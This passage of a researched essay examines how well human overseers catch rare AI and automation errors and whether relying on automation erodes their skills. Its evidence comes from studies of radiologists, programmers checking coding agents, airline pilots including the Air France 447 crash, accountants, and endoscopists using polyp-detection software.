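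Adding more reviewers doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous, knowing in advance how many of each to expect. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1 percent of them, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. If each reviewer has less than an even chance of catching an error, the majority of a larger panel is more likely to miss it. A hospital could act whenever any reviewer raises a flag, but that is another way of lowering the criterion, and it brings more false alarms.

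### When rarity does less harm, or the reverse

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) found no prevalence effect, meaning that participants did not reliably miss rare targets more often than common ones. Ten radiologists and ten novices each looked at 2,000 lung scans for at most one second per scan. A bulla (a pocket of air that is harmless on its own) appeared in 40 percent of the scans, a nodule that can be an early cancer in 8 percent, and a cancer in 2 percent. The radiologists missed 4.3 percent of the bullae and only 1.5 percent of the cancers. The novices missed 6.7 percent of the bullae and 11.5 percent of the cancers, but their results varied so much from person to person that this difference could be chance.

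Nakashima and colleagues think the radiologists did well on cancers because they knew how serious a cancer is. In the model, that knowledge corresponds to the cost ratio, and it lowered the criterion for serious lesions. It probably also helped that participants had to name the type of lesion, and that half of the scans contained a lesion, so "nothing there" never became the habitual answer.

The task was also easy, and the radiologists' d′ was about 4.5. Rarity matters much less to someone who can tell the cases apart that well. When 2 percent of images contain a target, an observer who minimizes total errors catches 92 percent of the targets with a d′ of 4.5, but only 17 percent with a d′ of 2. The Tokyo result is therefore compatible with the hospital study, where many of the cancers were hard to see. It suggests that expertise protects against the effect of rarity when it makes errors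 obvious, but an AI's errors may not be obvious to anyone.

People can also make the opposite mistake if they don't know how rare something is. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. An AI had passed these images to a person instead of classifying them itself. The participants weren't told how many of each kind to expect, and they received no feedback. They classified 62 percent of the smooth galaxies correctly when 90 percent of the galaxies were smooth, 72 percent when the mix was even, and 79 percent when smooth galaxies were the rare kind.

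So accuracy suffered on smooth galaxies, the common kind. Participants called at most two-thirds of the images smooth when nine in ten were. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a roughly even split and grew uneasy after a long run of one answer. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and mistakes in classifying galaxies harm nobody. But a new overseer might well be in the same position, with no idea how often the system is wrong and no way of finding out from the work itself.

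Deferral can also make difficult cases more common among those the person sees. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, each set to pass about a tenth of the images to a person. The methods passed on between 38 and 48 percent of the images that showed a collapsed lung, so the condition was four or five times as common in the images the person received as in the whole set. According to the model, that should help people find it. It doesn't help them catch the AI's confident mistakes, because they never see those images.

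### Rare targets and rare AI errors

In all of these experiments on rarity, people looked for a tool, a lesion or a type of galaxy. None measured how well people catch an AI's mistakes, which will often be rarer than those targets. If one mammogram in 200 shows a cancer and an AI misses a tenth of the cancers, its overseer will see a missed cancer once in 2,000 mammograms on average.

Patterson and Kunar's study comes closer, because its targets were rare and its AI was often wrong. In four experiments, 152 students without medical training each searched 300 mammograms, 10 percent of which showed a cancer. A simulated AI result appeared beside the image and was correct two-thirds of the time. Overall, students missed more cancers when the AI had not flagged the image, and they became less willing to report one. The researchers call this over-reliance.

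Some of that unwillingness was reasonable. Given the software's accuracy, the odds against a cancer were 4.5 to 1 on images it flagged and 18 to 1 on images it did not, so a good observer should have demanded more evidence of cancer on unflagged images. But the odds cannot explain why presentation also mattered. In some experiments the software displayed a message on every image, and in others only when it suspected a cancer. The absence of a message in the second group meant the same as "Cancer Absent" in the first, yet the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged images was larger when every image had a message. Students missed the fewest cancers when the software displayed a definite "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest.

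Direct evidence on rare machine errors is thinner, and much of it predates today's AI. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on people's tendency towards complacency, cites an experiment that varied how reliable an automated system was. People detected more of the system's failures when it failed more often. The prevalence effect would predict this, but so would complacency, because people who have stopped checking miss errors whatever their criterion for calling something an error. Even when the system was unreliable, people detected fewer errors than when working by hand.

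### Errors that leave no sign

Overseeing coding agents is harder in one way than reading mammograms, because the evidence of an error may not be visible until someone looks for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. For two of the tasks, the agent produced correct code. For another two, it produced code that failed the automatic checks, with a comment pointing out the problem. For the last two, it produced code that passed the checks but contained a silent defect. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

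The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. Rarity can't explain this poor result, because four of every six tasks started with a defect of some kind. The experiment studied hidden AI errors, but its agent failed far more often than one a firm would want to rely on.

In 65 of the 71 cases the programmer did something beyond running the required checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent to review its own code, so idleness doesn't explain the failures either. But in 34 of the 43 failures the programmer never produced any evidence that could have revealed the defect. In one task, the code added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show the problem, and a test with a cancelled charge would not show it at all. A programmer had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the balance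 wasn't zero. In five other failures, programmers produced evidence of the defect but misread it, and in the remaining four they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

The signal detection model treats the evidence as fixed and describes how the overseer should weigh it. This suits a mammogram fairly well, because the whole image is on the screen. A code reviewer has to create much of the evidence, so sensitivity (d′) depends partly on effort and partly on the ability to imagine how the work might have gone wrong. A stronger incentive to find errors could therefore raise the reviewer's sensitivity as well as lower the criterion. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

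Effort alone would probably not be enough. Self-rated beginners resolved 16.7 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent, and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures mean little, but the trend fits the idea that finding a hidden error takes some of the skill of writing the code. The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to their success. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

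Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people check better, but only briefly. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, although the difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty. If a single success is enough to make people relax, the overseers of an agent that fails once in a thousand tasks would be relaxed nearly all the time, and probably would be when its next error came.

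## What happened to the skills of pilots and accountants after automation?

Airlines and accounting departments relied on automation long before today's AI, so researchers have been able to study people who supervised it for years. The work on pilots grew out of the simpler question of how quickly people forget how to fly if they stop altogether. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

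Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, see the same difference in aviation rules. Pilots who haven't flown for almost two years may still fly without passengers when they can navigate by looking outside. To fly on instruments, which takes more thought, they must have flown within the past six months.

Supervising an autopilot might erode a pilot's skills less than not flying at all. Airline pilots can sometimes fly by hand. If they also follow what the automation is doing, for example by comparing each new course with a chart, the checking could keep their thinking skills in use.

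### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours. A qualified copilot sat beside each of them and carried out routine requests but offered no advice.

To measure hand-eye skill, the researchers had the pilots fly with the autopilot, then by hand with and without a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer). All 16 had practised flying without either aid in their original training, but only 2 said they still did so at least sometimes. They still flew fairly well. While descending towards the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on, and from 11 and 7 of 48 in the two hand-flown conditions. That difference was not statistically significant, but 16 pilots are too few to rule out a real one. They had more trouble when they abandoned a landing and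 climbed away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand-eye skills as rusty but largely intact.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which follows a pre-programmed route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. They had to use radio beacons instead, a method they had all learned but none had recently practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they remembered how to operate the equipment. But many then lost track of the flight, and only one pilot made no navigation errors. Seven were at least two nautical miles out of position at the point where a pilot who can't land must give up the approach. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away.

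A third test most closely resembled the task of checking a machine's output. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of failed instruments, then made instruments fail.

| What failed | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who cross-checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed the fault | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
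| One heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but this often didn't prevent the consequences. All five pilots who never looked at another altimeter left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the eleven who looked. When every airspeed reading was false, all but one of the pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. A stall happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Half of the pilots set off the warning no more than twice before resolving the problem, and the other half set it off between 4 and 13 times.

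Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for others.

The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so the results don't directly show a decline. The evidence for a decline is strongest in navigation, because every pilot had considerable training in it and most could no longer do it reliably. The evidence is weaker for diagnosing faults, because most pilots might always have struggled with a failure that set off no alarm.

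About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time when the flight computer was navigating, compared with 5 percent when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76), but mind-wandering was not linked to hand-eye errors. The researchers suggest that some pilots had stopped following what the computer was doing and lost their thinking skills through disuse. But a pilot who was just distracted that day would also have missed more headings, and a study of 16 people can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a person assigned to monitor a system may get no practice from it.

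### Recent practice and total experience

Studies with larger samples and stricter standards show that hand-eye skill also suffers from lack of practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, without a flight director. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than time since flight school or total flying hours did.

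Airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul routes at random, and the aircraft differ too, so comparing long-haul and short-haul pilots is an indirect way to measure the effect of practice. Still, the two groups can get very different amounts of practice. One long-haul copilot, whose record became public after an accident, had flown 368 hours in six months but made only 16 landings. A pilot like that logs hours quickly but spends very little time flying by hand.

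Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and found their performance below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate. This can be reconciled with the findings of Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. A pilot could fly too roughly to pass a certification test and still stay within those limits.

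### Air France 447

The copilot with 16 landings was flying Air France 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when it crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The crash could easily be read as a case of skill lost to automation, and *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, gives enough detail to test that reading.

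The Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, followed soon after by the automatic thrust control, and the flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection. The captain was on his rest break, so two copilots had to take over from the automation.

At that moment the aircraft was not very hard to fly. In BEA's simulation, with the controls left alone, it rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. The crew's main task was to recognise that the speed readings had failed. The procedure was then to switch off the remaining automatic guidance and set a known pitch and thrust.

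Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. It lasted 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. To recover, the pilot had to lower the nose, but he mostly kept pulling it up. The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, returned after about a minute and a half and didn't identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

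The cockpit displays made the problem harder to recognise. They listed consequences of the failure, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but no message showed that the airspeed readings disagreed. The flight director disappeared and came back, at times directing the pilot to raise the nose. The stall warning was also misleading. Its computers rejected the data when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning during the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling up, which stopped it.

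BEA gives some support to the idea that pilots had lost skill. It cites an internal Air France review that reported poor piloting by some long-haul and newly trained pilots, and "a notable loss of good sense and general aeronautical knowledge". BEA also points out that the safety system assumed pilots would remember how to recognise and recover from a stall, even though they might encounter one only a few times in a career.

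However, much of the evidence points to skills the copilots had never acquired. Neither had practised flying by hand or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Their experience of stalls came from basic training and one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they knew the warning was coming. BEA lists these gaps among the factors that explain the accident, along with the confusing displays and the breakdown of teamwork, but it doesn't list a decline in skills the crew once had. The pilot flying had 2,936 flying hours, about a sixth of the average in Casner and colleagues' study, so their fairly reassuring results for hand-eye skill may not apply to him.

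To compare the crew with others, BEA also studied 13 incidents in which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. It found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure, and those who heard a stall warning in such incidents often thought it was false. Yet the crews kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, except when they descended on purpose, and all of them got the autopilot back. As in the simulator, they handled the aircraft adequately but diagnosed the problem poorly. Because the sample included only flights that survived, it can't show how often a crew would lose control.

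The accident therefore clearly shows that the job required skills the crew didn't have when they needed them. It is much weaker evidence that automation had taken those skills away. The copilots may never have learned them (never-skilling), which fits the record at least as well as their having lost them (deskilling).

### The accountants who lost their software

Accountants don't take simulator tests, so an employer may discover what they have forgotten only when the software is gone. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish IT services firm where this happened. They use the pseudonyms AccComp for the firm and FixSyst for its software.

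AccComp had used FixSyst for over a decade to account for fixed assets, such as equipment that loses value over several years. This is difficult in Finland because a company may record a loss of value in its accounts without yet claiming it for tax. The two sets of figures then differ, and if nobody reconciles them, the gap can grow for years and become hard to trace. FixSyst calculated both sets and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 AccComp replaced it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to the accountants.

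The accountants had trusted FixSyst, with good reason. The tax office and the auditors had not complained about its reports, and its supplier kept it up to date with the law. The software had a help function that explained its reasoning, but the accountants rarely opened it. They paid little attention to seminars on changes in tax law, since FixSyst would apply the changes for them. One said that "you could trust the software doing things right" even without always understanding everything.

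When AccComp was choosing the new system, the accountants couldn't say exactly which features they needed, because they didn't know everything the old system did. The new package left out a feature that someone had described as a luxury, but that allocated certain depreciation differences to the assets. Nobody made those allocations for two years, and the accountants discovered the problem only when figures in the balance sheet didn't match.

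The accountants recovered their skills by studying the regulations, rebuilding FixSyst's tax form in a spreadsheet and comparing their calculations with FixSyst's old records. They also wrote manuals for one another, took courses and paid FixSyst's supplier for help with the hardest cases. One accountant, who had previously handled fixed assets alongside other work, now spent most of her time on them.

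The evidence for deskilling here is suggestive but limited. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 18 interviews, but only three interviewees had used both systems. The researchers relied on what those three remembered knowing and did not test them. One of the three had never done the work without FixSyst, so hers is another case of never-skilling.

The case shows more convincingly how a lack of skill can stay hidden. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe how relying on software makes both workers and their organisation complacent. People then pay less attention to what the software is doing, to maintaining their own competence and to whether the results are right. As workers' skill declines, both they and their managers may fail to notice.

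It is less clear how much the accountants' lost knowledge mattered while FixSyst was running. The reports were acceptable, and the accountants enjoyed the job more. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought automated software was highly beneficial and believed his team had been "caught off guard by complacency". But AccComp's accountants could be held legally responsible for tax reports they could no longer have prepared on their own.

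### How far this applies to overseeing AI

The skills that pilots kept best were scanning instruments and moving controls, which become nearly automatic with enough practice. Most overseers of AI don't use these skills. A radiologist or programmer checking an AI's work mostly needs knowledge and judgement, which is a reason to expect their skills to fade more than the pilots' hand-flying scores suggest. But reading an X-ray also depends on a trained eye, and neither the cockpit studies nor the interviews with accountants measured a similar skill.

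How much practice overseers get also depends on how they check the AI's work. A radiologist who examines each image before signing the AI's draft still practices reading X-rays, even if the draft influences what she sees. The accountants entered data into FixSyst and accepted the results, which gave them almost no practice at the calculations. We should therefore expect skill to fade faster in overseers who approve outputs without redoing the work, although none of these studies compared the two ways of checking.

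Another difference is that an alarm immediately alerted the Air France crew that they had to take over, while a wrong AI draft seldom triggers one. The instrument failures in Casner and colleagues' study are a closer match because the researchers had disabled the warnings. But in two of the three failures, the pilots could compare the faulty instrument with a working one nearby. An overseer checking an AI's draft may have nothing similar to compare it with.

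FixSyst followed fixed rules and seems to have made few mistakes, so the accountants' case is weak evidence of whether they could have caught a wrong figure. It is better evidence of whether they would have noticed a missing calculation. An accountant who doesn't know that a calculation is necessary has no reason to look for it. An overseer who has never done the work without AI could miss a gap in its output for the same reason.

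## Does working with AI weaken doctors' unaided performance?

Colonoscopy offers more direct evidence about AI, because the same doctors have examined patients with and without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. The doctor looks for and removes growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Doctors miss 20 to 26 percent of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a 2026 review.

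Computer-aided detection software analyses the colonoscopy video live and marks anything that looks like a polyp, typically with a box. The doctor decides whether it is one. Researchers usually measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The measure is crude because finding one adenoma counts the same as finding five, and the rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas.

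*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI software and 36.7 percent when they did not. Results in everyday practice have been less impressive. Zhou's own hospital tried such a system for three months, saw no significant benefit and stopped using it.

Unlike those comparisons, studies in Poland, Japan and Norway have measured unaided performance, meaning how well a person who normally works with AI does the task without it. Their results conflict.

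### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021, as part of a trial, the centres installed detection software that turned on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers used past records to compare unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the system.

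The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4 percent of 648, a relative drop of about a fifth. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69, where 1 would mean no change. The 95 percent interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.53 to 0.89. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

The fall was very uneven, however. The rate fell by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points at the two centres where it had been highest, and by 0.8 and 3.8 points at the other two. Among the doctors, the five women's rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women performed about a quarter of the procedures but accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall.

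UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a US programme on diagnostic quality, concludes that the top performers declined the most. Budzyń and colleagues' paper doesn't firmly support this, because it compares centres with high and low initial rates, and most doctors performed too few procedures to compare individuals reliably. The researchers also warn of regression to the mean. If a centre's initial rate was high partly by luck, it would probably have dropped anyway. That could explain why the highest rates fell furthest, but it can't easily explain why the average fell too.

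The commentary also says the software raised detection while it was on. In the three months after installation, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the 734 colonoscopies they performed with it. That rate is higher than the 22.4 percent on AI-free days, though the gap could easily be chance, and lower than the 28.4 percent before the software was installed.

This counts against the view that the doctors simply came to depend on the AI, because they should then have done well when they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups had been using it and had got worse without it. That may be right, but it is at least as likely that something else lowered detection that winter, whether or not the doctors used the AI.

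Several things besides the software could explain the study's result. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres gave the vacated places to patients on the diagnostic waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that a heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. The workload may not have been heavier, since the new patients replaced screening patients. The study also has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so nobody can check whether they hurried.

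The change in patients may matter more. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and included more men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had a colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation, because the study compares an autumn with a winter. The study had no comparison group of centres that never installed the software, so it can't show whether detection fell there too.

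The Polish researchers have become more cautious. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In a later reply to letters about the paper, they called it hypothesis-generating and said that clinical studies still had to determine whether the effect was genuine.

### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline at a Japanese hospital between January 2021 and December 2023. The hospital had put detection software in half its colonoscopy rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

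The researchers classed doctors as high detectors if they had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before the software arrived, and as low detectors otherwise. They tracked unaided colonoscopies with a running score, which improves when a doctor finds an adenoma and worsens when they don't, and compared it with limits for acceptable performance. Over the three years, high detectors got better at unaided work, while low detectors showed no significant change.

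The software was clearly useful at this hospital. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same study, reports adenoma detection rates of 40.5 percent with the software and 32.4 percent without it. The doctors had the software available for three years, and their unaided work apparently didn't suffer.

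But doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The study had no group that never used the software, so it cannot show whether doctors would have improved more without it. The running score is also better at detecting unacceptable work than at detecting a modest decline, so a doctor who started well above the standard could get somewhat worse and still meet it.

Henry and East (2026) raised a further doubt in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointing out that doctors in the Japanese study found more advanced adenomas and more cancers without the software. They suggested that the software draws attention to trivial polyps at the expense of serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reported 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 invasive cancers without the software, compared with 72 and 16 with it.

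The reply's percentages for high-grade adenomas, 4.6 and 3.0, look further apart than the counts do, apparently because they are shares of all growths found rather than of patients. The software finds many extra small polyps, which lowers the share of serious growths even if doctors find just as many of them. Per patient, only the difference in cancers is notable.

The Japanese team thinks the two groups of patients differed in some way the matching did not capture. This seems to me a more plausible explanation of the cancer result than distraction, because the cancers averaged about two centimetres across and doctors were unlikely to overlook them with or without a box on the screen. But if the groups did differ, that weakens the reassuring result too.

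If the unaided group happened to include more people with cancer, it may also have included more people with adenomas. In that case, its doctors would have scored better against a fixed standard than their skill warranted.

### Taking the software away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Before the study, six of the doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The doctors estimated polyp size by eye, using an instrument for comparison.

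| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Only the less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Neither group showed a significant gain or loss after the software was removed.

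The odds ratio of 1.03 suggests that the less experienced group did not keep more than half of its gain, even though its average detection rate makes it look that way. Unlike the average, the ratio takes into account which doctor performed each procedure. Three of the seven doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates. The group's average therefore rose partly because these three performed so few of the procedures.

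By the final phase, their patients were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15 percent, down from 26). Doctors find polyps less often in younger people and in people with that disease, so the change should have raised the rate and could have hidden some loss of skill. The paper describes adjusting for patient characteristics, but the two odds ratios in the table don't include that adjustment. The doctors were also still learning. On average, they performed their final-phase procedures about a year and a half after their first-phase ones, and ordinary experience could have made up for any skill they lost by using the software.

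The six experienced doctors are a better test of deskilling, since they had less left to learn and all but one performed more than 100 procedures in the final phase. Compared with the start, three found polyps less often and three found them more often.

### Why the results differ

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The interval for the odds ratio among Norway's experienced doctors extends down to 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The difference between the two studies' odds ratios is just small enough to be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues did not find deskilling, but they could have missed a moderate amount of it.

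The Norwegian study may also have missed a decline because its measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before the software was introduced and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. If doctors there did start missing more polyps, they were probably missing small adenomas. However, the Norwegian measure includes serrated lesions, which are flatter, less conspicuous growths that can also lead to cancer, and the Polish measure leaves out most of these.

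Pedersen and colleagues suggest timing as another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps people who are used to the software drawing a box search less carefully on days without it, and recover once they stop using it altogether. This would explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ, but not why doctors in Japan, who also alternated between aided and unaided work, showed no decline.

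The length of exposure doesn't explain the pattern either. The loss was greatest after three months of AI use in Poland and smallest after three years in Japan, the opposite of what we would expect if skill declined steadily with use.

Doctors who ignore the software won't get much worse when it is removed. This may apply to Norway's experienced endoscopists, who found no more polyps with it than without. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been reluctant to rely on it. This explanation doesn't fit Japan either, where doctors found many more adenomas with the software but did not get worse without it.

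*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, points out that developers of the software were among the study's authors. This is a fair reason for caution, but the three studies don't come from opposing groups of researchers. Yuichi Mori, a researcher at the University of Oslo, is an author of the Polish and Norwegian papers and of the Japanese conference abstract. He has declared consultancy fees from Olympus, which made the software used in the Polish study, but that study's result was not good publicity for the company.

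The same editorial wrongly says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. Every doctor in the study was highly experienced, and the error makes the result seem easier to dismiss. Sánchez's review makes the decline seem better established than it is. The Polish study is the only one on skill retention in colonoscopy that it appraises, and it doesn't report that two others found no decline.

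The studies give some reason to suspect that AI can reduce doctors' unaided detection, but little reason to think it usually does. The fall in detection in Poland is probably too large for AI alone to have caused it, because detection was also below its old level when the software was on. The Japanese and Norwegian studies make a large and lasting loss less likely, though neither rules out a small one.

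### A loss of skill or a change of habit

Even if AI caused the whole fall in the Polish study, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with nearly three decades of experience could lose it in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues explain their result similarly, suggesting that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. On this explanation, doctors can still recognise an adenoma but look for it less carefully.

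A little evidence suggests that detection software changes how doctors scan the screen. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which several of these papers cite, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was running. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter about the Polish study, take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's markings and stop searching for polyps themselves. But the experiment measured what doctors did with the software on, so it doesn't show that they search less once it is off, as they would have to for this to explain the Polish result.

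Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation, in another letter with the same title as the paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When software reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or judging which growths matter. They would then get worse at unaided scanning but better at one of these other tasks. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish study recorded no such improvement. If doctors had become better at exposing the lining, one might expect them to find more adenomas with the software on than they used to find without it, and they didn't.

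If a hospital's AI software fails, doctors who have only relaxed might recover as soon as someone tells them to search properly, or might need a few days to get back into the habit. Doctors who have lost the skill would need practice. To distinguish relaxation from lost skill, researchers would have to test the same doctors without AI, both during the period when they normally use it and repeatedly after they stop. None of the three studies did both.

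### Finding polyps and catching what the AI missed

Even with the software on, all these doctors practised most of the job in every procedure. They steered the camera, cleaned and inspected the lining, decided what each growth was and removed it. In Poland and Japan they also had regular unaided work. The Norwegian result therefore offers little reassurance to a hospital that plans to have AI do the whole task and leave doctors only to approve it. The Polish result, if AI did cause it, might understate the effect on doctors' skill in such a hospital.

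The studies also measured task skill, but an overseer needs checking skill too. Suppose that 100 adenomas come into view and the software marks 90 of them. A doctor who used to find 80 without help now finds only 70. That drop doesn't show whether the software marks the 10 that the doctor has started to miss. If it marks all of them, patients lose nothing as long as it is running. If it marks none of them, the doctor no longer adds any adenomas to what the software finds.

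Doctors must also reject the boxes that the software draws around harmless tissue, and the adenoma detection rate doesn't measure this. Doctors remove more harmless polyps when they use the software. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, puts the increase at 11 to 39 percent. Each unnecessary removal carries a small risk and creates work for a pathologist.

Some adenomas never appear on the screen because they sit behind a fold that the doctor hasn't opened out. The software can't mark what the camera doesn't show, and Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current systems don't warn the doctor about unseen areas of the lining. Exposing these adenomas therefore depends entirely on the doctor's technique. A detection rate doesn't show whether adenomas were missed through poor technique or poor recognition, and a missed adenoma isn't recorded unless someone examines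 the patient again.

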